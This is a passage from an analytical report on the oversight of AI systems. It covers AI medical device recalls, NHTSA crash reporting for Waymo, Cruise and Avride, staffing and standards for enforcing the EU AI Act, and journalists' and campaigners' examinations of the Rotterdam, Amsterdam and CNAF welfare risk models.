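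Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that listed companies sell more devices, so more people can discover their faults. The researchers did not adjust for sales or use, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

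*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) linked recalls of 903 devices to clinical evidence and to MAUDE reports. It too found more recalls among devices with no information on clinical studies. Devices with reports of incorrect use had an estimated 3.3 times the recall hazard, but the interval of 0.97 to 10.7 is compatible with no effect.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) identifies adverse event reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for other 510(k) devices. Either AI devices cause fewer problems, or people use them less and notice fewer of their errors.

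### Twenty reports and five

Suppose regulators have received 20 reports about system A and five about system B. If the two systems had the same failure rate, amount of use and share of failures reported, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The difference is therefore probably not chance. But it still says nothing about which system is safer, because the number of reports depends on three things:

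reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported.

Regulators usually know only the number on the left. Two sets of assumptions lead to opposite conclusions:

| | Uses | Share reported | Reports | Actual failures | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: system A | 1 million | 50% | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Case 1: system B | 1 million | 50% | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Case 2: system A | 10 million | 50% | 20 | 40 | 4 |
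| Case 2: system B | 500,000 | 10% | 5 | 50 | 100 |

A fails four times as often as B in the first case, but B fails 25 times as often as A in the second, although the regulator has the same reports in both.

Sales figures would help with the first unknown, but the share of failures reported is harder to find out. That share tends to be higher for companies that monitor their products closely, so an agency that ranked companies by number of reports would penalise the careful ones. To estimate it, somebody has to look for failures independently, for example by checking a random sample of patients, and then count how many of those failures were reported.

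### Crash reports on automated vehicles

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered a list of manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Its Standing General Order covers vehicles that drive themselves, such as robotaxis, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. A crash counts if the system was active at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting because the software switched itself off just before impact.

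NHTSA relaxed the rules from June 2025:

| Event | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar person struck | 1 day | 5 days |
| Air bag deployment; a towed vehicle (now only for self-driving vehicles) | 5 days | 5 days |
| Lesser crash of a self-driving vehicle | Monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000 or in certain other cases, such as when no other vehicle was involved |
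| No reportable crash that month | Report confirming this | No report |

Each deadline starts when the company learns of the crash or of an allegation that it happened, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) gives the agency's reasons. Its own follow-up on the one-day reports often started several days later, and most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash anyway. NHTSA expects the current rules to take companies about 19,200 hours a year, down from 31,300. Those savings are sensible, but the dropped "nothing to report" filings let readers distinguish a company that had stated it had no crashes from one that had failed to report.

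In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry titled *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). According to press coverage, the inquiry concerned reports that Tesla submitted months late.

Anyone can download the crash data, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its system was designed for, and the description of what happened. NHTSA withholds the information while it considers the request. An outsider checking a system against its documentation would most want these fields. Without them, a reader may know that a car hit a cyclist in March but not which version of the system the car was using or whether it was designed for those conditions.

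Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. In its guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. Researchers can still look for patterns among the crashes without knowing mileage. For example, Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorted 1,493 crashes by what the self-driving vehicle was doing beforehand and by the type of collision.

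The order runs for three years from its 2025 amendment. NHTSA planned to propose a permanent version, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. In May 2026, NHTSA also applied for a three-year extension of the separate approval that federal agencies need to collect such information.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, stopped for such a bus in Atlanta and then drove around it while children were getting off.

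NHTSA learned of this incident from the media. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened its investigation, is dated 17 October and lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. Waymo hadn't broken the General Order by not reporting the incident, because the order covers only crashes and the car hit nobody. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the investigators guessed that there had been other cases.

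NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December, shows that the company already knew more than the investigators did. In mid-September, Waymo had widely deployed new software that changed how its cars predicted what other vehicles would do. The software wrongly determined that some cars were blocking a school bus, so they moved off to get out of the bus's way. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October because they were already investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. The company updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December it decided to treat the fix as a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

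This fault is much like the one in the Vienna example, where an update unintentionally changed a system's behaviour. Waymo found its fault within weeks because it could count both the violations and the trips. NHTSA got this explanation only after it had begun to investigate. On 3 December, a week before the recall filing, NHTSA sent Waymo a formal request, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), telling the company it was looking for similar incidents.

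The fix did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board investigates accidents independently of NHTSA and has not yet determined the cause. The recall described a fault in which a car misjudged whether it was in the way. In January the car stopped correctly, but a person gave it the wrong answer, which the software fix presumably could not have prevented.

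On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to establish whether the software update was an adequate remedy and what had caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 school bus violations and Atlanta schools another six. But NHTSA marked the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

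A statement that most incidents came after the fix is hard to interpret without the total and the dates. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from ten to about 2.5. This calculation ignores changes in the size of the fleet and the months when schools were closed. Calculating a proper rate would require the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. That number is not public, though Waymo may know it.

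Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that there were no incidents. The first incident in Waymo's chronology led to no citation, and the company found it only through its monitoring.

### What Cruise left out

NHTSA's rules required Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to report the worst known robotaxi crash, but its report was incomplete. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres.

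Cruise staff met federal and state regulators the next day. They planned to show a video of the crash rather than describe it, and they did not mention the dragging. Internet problems probably kept some of the regulators from seeing the dragging in the video, according to a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired. The written report that Cruise sent NHTSA under the General Order also left out the dragging.

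California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned how a Cruise vehicle had behaved after a collision from another government agency, which it did not name. The department asked Cruise for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at the first meeting. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision.

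In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Someone who read only the crash data would have had no reason to doubt Cruise's account, because a car could plausibly hit a pedestrian and stop. The omission came out because there was a video and two agencies compared what they knew. NHTSA has argued that written reports can be slower because companies call it anyway after notable crashes. That argument looks weaker here, because Cruise contacted the regulators immediately and left out the same fact in conversation as in its report.

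### Reports as a reason to investigate

Regulators can reasonably reply that nobody designed these reports to measure rates. NHTSA says it uses crash reports to identify crashes that need follow-up. A biased and incomplete set can be good enough for that purpose, as long as it includes the cases that matter. One report of a pacemaker that stops without warning may justify an investigation, however many of the devices are in use.

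The system has worked this way with Avride, a smaller robotaxi developer, which reported 21 incidents under the General Order between December 2025 and April 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 May and demanded more information in June, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), and by August Avride had filed a recall. NHTSA's opening notice listed the crash reports by number, so anyone can look up the evidence that led to the investigation.

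The reporting requirement also worked when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, as the agency noted when it opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026).

The reply is weaker in the other cases. Crash reporting did not alert NHTSA to the school bus problem, because there had been no crash. In the Cruise case, the report alerted the agency to a crash but left out the part that most needed investigating. For AI medical devices, the public data an investigator would use to follow up often lack a date and never include a location.

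Agencies can't avoid rates entirely either. An agency with a dozen investigators and hundreds of devices has to decide which devices to examine first. If it starts with those that have the most reports, it is treating the number of reports as a measure of risk, even if it never publishes a ranking.

### Harms that nobody reports

Reports tend to come from harms that are visible, sudden and easy to trace to a machine:

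| Harm | Who could notice | Likely record |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi hits a child | People at the scene; the car's sensors | Crash report within five days |
| Robotaxi passes a school bus | Bus cameras, bystanders, the operator | Citation, complaint or news story |
| Glucose meter gives a wrong reading | The patient, if another test disagrees | MAUDE report, if the patient complains |
| Diagnostic model becomes less accurate for one group | Someone who compares many patients' results | Usually none |
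| Hiring tool ranks women too low | Someone who compares many applicants' scores | Usually none |

Unlike the American rules, the AI Act requires reports on the last kind of harm, but only once the provider knows about it. If the first year of reporting under the Act brings in hundreds of reports about machines and three about hiring tools, regulators will learn very little from those counts about which does more harm.

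Regulators would learn more about hiring tools from figures that don't depend on someone noticing an incident. The quarterly reports that Babic and colleagues propose for medical devices could be adapted to include selection rates for men and women, the number of applicants used to calculate them, and the date of each change to the underlying language model.

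## Surveys, interviews and counts of the bodies that do the checking

Quarterly figures on a hiring tool are useful only if an authority has staff to read them. In summer 2026, many EU states had not yet chosen an authority, and most of the standards explaining how to meet the AI Act's requirements were still drafts.

### National authorities

Every member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority (the body that designates and supervises notified bodies). A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations.

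The fullest recent count comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website on the Act. On 17 June 2026, nine states had named both authorities, twelve had partly done so, usually with a bill or proposal pending, and six had named neither. The total has probably risen since, because several bills were moving forward, including one that Poland's lower house had passed a few days earlier. But governments were still presenting their work on these appointments at a meeting in November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

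Other counts vary widely. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists one contact point per state. In April 2026 only eight of the 27 entries had a name, and three of those were awaiting a final national decision. Denmark's entry was empty although its law had been in force since August 2025, so the list partly measures how quickly names reach the Commission's website. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* presumably includes the many bodies that already inspect toys, lifts and medical devices. Both kinds of figure can be right, because a state may have dozens of inspectorates with some responsibility for AI and still have no law that puts one of them in charge of hiring software.

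Austria, where our CV-tool company is based, had named neither authority in June, though its broadcasting and telecoms regulator ran a service desk to help with the Act. The Commission's list of bodies that protect fundamental rights included 19 from Austria. Under the amended Act, those bodies will have nobody to ask for a company's records until Austria names a market surveillance authority. This does little harm while hiring tools don't need a file, but it would matter a great deal once that requirement applies in December 2027.

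Germany was further along. Its cabinet adopted a bill in February 2026 that gives both roles to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. As of June, the bill still had to pass both chambers of parliament. Ireland had already given market surveillance powers to 15 existing bodies in 2025. In August 2026 it appointed a chairwoman and board for a new national AI Office that will coordinate the work, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

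The Act requires states to give their authorities adequate staff, money and equipment. The Future of Life Institute's count covers names and laws but not staff or budgets, so it doesn't distinguish a state that hires twenty engineers from one that adds AI to the duties of an overworked consumer agency. New York's experience suggests that this difference matters. The city department had the power to enforce the hiring law but overlooked most of the potential violations that the state Comptroller's staff later found.

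### The AI Office and the AI Board

The AI Office has about 140 staff, according to Agence Europe, but only some of them work on the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that uses the new powers over models at 36 people in late July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a late September New York Times article that put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40. The newspaper's reporters interviewed more than 20 people for the article, which covers how governments are falling behind AI, and found that the Office was still building the technical knowledge that enforcement needs.

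AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase enforcement staff to 160 by 2030. It predicts that a team of 36 will mainly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. That seems likely, because although a formal request for information takes little time to send, somebody then has to read the answer, notice what the company left out, and decide whether to test the model. From December 2027 the Office will also supervise many high-risk systems built by the same provider as their underlying model, and knowing how to test a model for cyberattack skills is little help in judging whether a ranking tool treats women fairly.

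The Office can draw on outside knowledge. It has a lead scientific adviser and a scientific panel, which first met in person on 23 November, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. But most of the panel's members are academics with other jobs.

The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, held its ninth meeting on 17 September. The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) lists the Commission's enforcement work, the next steps in applying the Act, and a new action plan on cybersecurity among the topics. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, adds recent AI incidents, cooperation between market surveillance authorities, and conformity assessment before sale, and compares the agenda to the operating plan of a regulator with a caseload. The comparison is fair for general-purpose models but premature for high-risk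 systems, because there are no high-risk cases yet and some states were still choosing the authority that would handle them.

### One finished standard

The EU has so far cited only one harmonised standard for the AI Act in its Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, companies that follow it are presumed to comply. The European standards bodies adopted this one, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and the EU cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

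Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the state of most of the other drafts in July:

| Subject | Standard | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Approved; cited in October |
| Terms and classification | prEN 18288 | Public consultation until 16 July |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July |
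| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation over; drafters working through comments |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Consultation expected in September |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Consultation expected in September |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Not on the Danish list; a working draft in January |

On 21 October the European Parliament's research service found that all but the first were still in development. It also noted that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, whose developers have the Code of Practice instead.

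The finished standard covers how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader set of standards and not specific to any sector. The Vienna company could follow it fully, with a named manager for every update, and still have no agreed method of testing whether its tool disadvantages women. The standards on bias and accuracy, which would matter most for that question, are among the furthest behind.

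Nannini and colleagues report that, to speed things up, the standards bodies decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive consultation vote, aiming for the end of 2026. Companies would still have to wait for the standards to be cited in the Official Journal. The first standard took three months to get from adoption to citation. If the standards bodies adopted the bias standard in March 2027 and citation took as long, providers of hiring tools would have about six months to apply it before the rules start.

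Outsiders have had little chance to follow the drafting. In early 2026 only the text on quality management had been through public consultation, and confidentiality rules prevented Nannini and colleagues from quoting the other main drafts. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, after an inquiry into how transparent and inclusive it is (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). According to the Ombudsman, the Commission said during the inquiry that it reviews each standard before citing it. By then, the drafters have already chosen what companies must measure.

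### How accurate is accurate enough?

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but gives no numbers. For example, a company that sells cameras for spotting banned football fans might state in its file that they wrongly flag one visitor in 10,000. In a crowd of 40,000, the cameras would wrongly flag about four people per match. If they also correctly flagged five banned fans, four of the nine alarms would be wrong.

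One assessor might accept this because a steward compares each face with a photo before acting, while another might reject it because stewards tend to trust the machine. They could also disagree about robustness, for example if the cameras miss two of the five in heavy rain. Both assessors have read the law and the test results correctly, but they have no agreed answer to how many errors are acceptable in a football stadium.

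Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, argue that AI assessors normally have many ways to measure accuracy, robustness, bias and explainability, but no consensus on what result counts as compliance in a given setting. Much of conformity assessment will therefore depend on the judgement of experts from different professions. An engineer assessing robustness looks for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer considers the obligation and the state of the art, and neither can easily tell whether the other's answer is good enough.

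They propose a five-stage cycle in which assessors record how they turned a legal requirement into a test and why they accepted the result, so that others can learn from it. They have illustrated it with two pilot cases, so nobody knows yet whether authorities would keep such records. But the problem they describe is real. If an assessor in Lisbon accepts four false alarms per match and one in Warsaw accepts one, the same law sets different limits in the two cities, and companies have a reason to get their cameras assessed in Lisbon.

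A standard would only partly solve this problem. It can specify the metric, the size of the test and the groups to compare, which would at least make files comparable, but it can hardly set an acceptable error rate for every use, from football grounds to border crossings.

### Notified bodies

No state appears to have designated a notified body under the AI Act by early 2026, and there is no clear sign of a first designation since. A state can't designate one until it has a notifying authority, which many states still lacked in June.

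This would be a serious problem for biometrics if the rules applied today. Until the standards are ready, a provider can't assess a biometric system on its own, and it might not find a notified body anywhere in the EU to assess it. The stadium company could therefore be unable to sell its product lawfully, even if the product were excellent.

EU medical device certification shows the effects of having too few assessors. A stricter law that applied from May 2021 required manufacturers to get new certificates for devices already on sale. In a 2022 survey of 475 manufacturers by the trade association MedTech Europe, certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before. The assessors, known as notified bodies, reported 8,120 applications and 1,990 certificates in their own returns for October 2022.

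The survey comes from an industry that wanted more time, and it did not include the notified bodies, which blamed part of the delay on incomplete applications. The notified bodies' own counts don't measure waiting times, because some of the 8,120 applications had only just arrived. Still, both sources suggest delays, and in March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type.

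Makers of AI medical devices will mostly depend on these same notified bodies, which will have to check data quality and human oversight in addition to what they check now. The bodies will need people who understand both medicine and machine learning, whom hospitals, software companies and regulators also want to hire.

### What auditors report

Auditors have been checking hiring tools in New York City since 2023. For a study published in 2024, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the city's law. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and tool vendors. They also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four different roles that people were filling under that name.

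As in the Vienna example, an auditor needs data from both the vendor and the employers, and either can refuse to provide it or may not have collected it. A European market surveillance authority will have legal powers that New York's auditors lack, but it can't order a company to hand over data that nobody recorded.

Sixteen interviews are enough to learn what kinds of problems auditors meet, but not how often they meet them. The interviewees worked within the regime, so they probably didn't include rejected applicants or employers that decided the law didn't cover them. Both groups might have described different failures.

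In a larger study, published in 2025, Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and examined 435 audit tools. Many of the tools help auditors evaluate a system, but few help them discover harms or get anyone to act on the results. A new authority could therefore buy software that compares men's and women's scores, but would have more trouble finding software that identifies career gaps as something to check.

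### Does the postponement help?

Judging by these counts, the original date of 2 August 2026 looks unworkable. With no standard cited and perhaps no notified body designated, companies would have had to guess what the law required. In many states, no authority could have told them whether they had guessed right. Careful companies would have spent money on tests that a later standard might make useless. The extra sixteen months give the standards bodies time to finish, and governments time to pass laws and hire people, before anybody depends on the results.

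The opposing argument is that people learn to assess AI systems by assessing them. Buscemi and colleagues say that putting the requirements into practice, through bias tests, robustness tests and human oversight procedures, produces the evidence regulators learn from. They don't criticise the postponement. Without a legal duty, though, there will be fewer of these tests and procedures, and authorities will see fewer of the results. An inspector who starts in January 2027 could go most of a year without any legally required file to read.

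The Act provides for practice in advance in regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. But the amendment also postponed the deadline for opening these, from August 2026 to August 2027. A state that opens its sandbox on the deadline will have four months to learn from it before the Annex III rules start. Buscemi and colleagues also cite a review of ten years of sandboxes in finance, which found little evidence that the benefits to participating firms improved regulation more widely.

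Evidence from medical devices partly supports both sides. The number of notified bodies under the new device law grew from 36 in early 2023 to about 50 two years later, so capacity can grow during an extension. But that extension covered only older devices. New ones still needed certificates under the new law, so assessors had real cases to work on throughout. Future assessors under the AI Act will not have such cases during its postponement.

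The extra time will therefore probably help with standards and appointments, but much less with judgement unless authorities arrange some practice of their own. The Commission is doing this with its draft template for the fundamental-rights assessments that some deployers must carry out from December 2027. Uuk reports that it asked for volunteers to try out the template more than a year before the duty begins. National authorities could do the same with technical documentation by asking a few vendors for draft files in 2027 and testing the tools against them. If Austria has an authority to ask it, the Vienna company might well agree to take part.

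## Cases in which outsiders obtained or were refused the records

Journalists and campaigners have examined governments' automated systems for years, usually without a legal right to a file like the one the AI Act requires. Four of the cases below concern models that help choose which benefit recipients to investigate. The other two, about breast implants and diesel cars, are older and show how certification worked when manufacturers cheated. The questions in each case are what outsiders obtained, what right they had to it, what it showed, and whether the Act's technical documentation would have shown the same thing.

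The last question applies to the welfare models only if they would count as high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agency could argue that it uses its model only to choose whom to investigate, and that officials decide about the benefits later. That argument seems weak when the purpose of the investigation is to find benefits to cut, but no court has ruled on it.

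### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its about 30,000 welfare recipients by how likely they were to be breaking the rules. The city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some had to send in bank statements, while others had home visits, where officials reportedly looked through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's model. It sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe, and of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam released this much. The city first released the source code, the list of variables and its own performance tests, then the trained model after months of negotiation. It withheld the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts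 of each variable instead. The reporters then found real rows of data that the city had mistakenly left in the code behind the charts. Together, these disclosures gave them both white-box and outside-the-box access.

The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It ran each person's data through 500 small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1.

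To isolate the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the data. They marked everyone in one copy as a woman and everyone in the other as a man, left all else unchanged, and ran both through the model. The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. Having poor rather than good Dutch made a person about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. When the reporters changed several traits at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

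A provider that compared only average scores would also have underestimated how much its model penalised women. Women's average score in the original data was about 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender in the paired copies produced a difference of almost 0.02. The gap in the original data was smaller because other traits that were more common among women lowered their scores.

The reporters could show that the model scored women as riskier. But because they did not know which people in the data had broken the rules, they could not tell whether women broke them more often or whether the model made more mistakes about women. They could also see that the training data was poor, since it contained 52 people under 27 when a representative sample would have had about 880, even though age influenced the score most.

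In the city's own tests, the model was only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks found a breach in about 21% of cases. If "50% more accurate" means finding 1.5 times as many breaches in the same number of cases, investigators would have found a breach in about 32% of the cases the model chose, and none in the other two thirds.

None of this was in the public description of the system. In an article for the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, the reporters recall that Accenture had advertised "unbiased citizen outcomes" and that a Rotterdam alderman said there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output. The code contained a script for checking whether the model selected too many people from certain groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Rotterdam says it stopped using the model in 2021, before the investigation came out, because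 other internal checks had found bias that the city could not remove.

An Annex IV file would have revealed the inputs and the weak performance. It might still have omitted the effect of language, because the unused script covered only gender, age, district and relationship status. An inspector who noticed about 20 language variables among the inputs could have asked for a test of their effect.

The Act might also have made the reporters' work easier. Rotterdam had the model developed and used it under its own name, so it would have been the provider and would have kept the file itself. People could then have requested the file under freedom-of-information law, and they would have known exactly what to ask for because Annex IV lists its required contents. The city could still have withheld parts to protect privacy or trade secrets. People can't request the file on the Vienna company's CV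 tool this way, because freedom-of-information laws generally don't apply to private companies.

### Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. When Lighthouse Reports asked in January 2023 for the records of Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications, the city complied at once. It had built the model with 15 inputs, excluding gender, nationality and age, and had chosen a type of model whose scores people can trace to each input.

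Applicants' privacy was still an obstacle, so the reporters designed tests that the city ran on its own computers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that they received only totals, broken down by groups such as men and women. They had to trust the city not to invent the numbers, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the totals did cover whether investigations turned out to be justified, which Rotterdam had withheld.

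For the first version of the model, the answer to whether it was fair depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were blameless but flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures favour Dutch citizens and the second favours everyone else. The reason is in the last two rows. Dividing the third by the fourth gives the share of applicants who were blameless, which is 53% for Dutch citizens and 40% for the others. When two groups differ like this, correcting an imperfect model on one measure generally makes it worse on another. (The difference may itself be partly a product of bias, since caseworkers decided who counted as blameless.)

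The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, applicants without Dutch citizenship were about 30% worse off than those with it, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as badly off as those with a Western one. The city then changed how much weight each past case had in training, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared.

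In mid-2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others, whereas the first version had put men and foreigners at a disadvantage. The model also flagged more people than the city wanted and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. In November the city cancelled the project, which it estimated had cost €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

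The 22% difference may be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, the 95% interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from about 0.98 to 1.52, so chance could explain the difference. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the interval would be about 1.06 to 1.40, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. In either case, the city could no longer claim to have shown that the model was fair, which was its condition for continuing.

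Even a careful, honest file written before the pilot would have been wrong about how the model would perform, because it would have recorded near-equal results on the measure the city chose. The problem appeared only when the city kept counting errors in real use, which is the purpose of the Act's post-market monitoring duty. The reporters found that the model also wrongly flagged parents more often, a comparison the city had not made.

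The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an automatically translated entry in the Dutch algorithm register, marks Smart Check as out of use but does not give the pilot's results. The entry was last changed in September 2025. It still claims that the model treats nearly all groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff do, and it still says that the city will decide after the pilot whether the method is an improvement. Someone who relied on the register would learn that the model existed and that the city had dropped it, but not why.

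Cancelling the model left the process unfair, because caseworkers went back to choosing the cases. The city's tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often than men and foreigners. Hardly any organisation tests its human process this way, so readers of a file usually have nothing to compare a model's errors with.

### The French family benefits agency

The CNAF, France's family benefits agency, pays benefits to 13.8 million households and uses a risk score to help choose which ones to check. The score estimates the likelihood that the agency has overpaid a household. In 2023 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net used the French law on access to administrative documents to obtain the code of two old versions. The 2014 version gave higher scores to single parents, particularly recently divorced ones, and to some recipients of a disability benefit, according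 to the AI Incident Database. The agency would not release the version it was using.

On 15 October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) argued that the score put marginalised people under suspicion from the outset. A year later, the French ombudsman sent the court an opinion that, according to the campaigners, confirmed the discrimination. Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

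That month the agency introduced a new model and published its code. The model is a logistic regression, which means that the score *p* comes from a weighted sum:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the household, and each *b* is the published weight for that fact. Raising *e* to the power of a weight gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the corresponding fact multiplies the odds of an overpayment. If being out of work had an odds ratio of 1.5, for example, it would raise a household's risk from 10% to about 14%. Anyone can now do this calculation for every variable without access to the agency's computers.

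CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) says that the designers left nationality, gender and address out of the model. The model includes income, work status, the amount of certain benefits, and whether a guardian manages the household's file. The last of these may well be a proxy for disability.

The campaigners now had the code of two old versions and the newest one, but not the version in use when they sued. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief to the court, they requested that version on 28 January 2026 and had not yet received an answer. The brief also notes that the agency was still defending the secrecy of its current code in a submission of 20 January, five days after publishing that code.

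The weights alone do not show which people the model selects, because that also depends on how common each trait is and which traits occur together. To learn who was selected, the campaigners relied on a study by the agency's statisticians. Some of the organisations sit on the agency's AI ethics committee, which had received the study. The study covered everyone on benefits in 2024 and found that recipients of several benefits, including minimum income support and help for disabled children, were over-represented among the top 5% of scores under both the old and new models.

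The agency told the court that its own study was not reliable. The campaigners replied, correctly, that a study of every recipient can't suffer from sampling error. But the top 5% by score comes to about 680,000 households, and the agency made only about 254,000 checks based on the score in 2021, so the people it checked could differ from the wider group. This seems unlikely, because the agency checked almost all of the top 1%, according to the ethics committee's minutes. The agency could easily settle the point by publishing the figures for those it checked.

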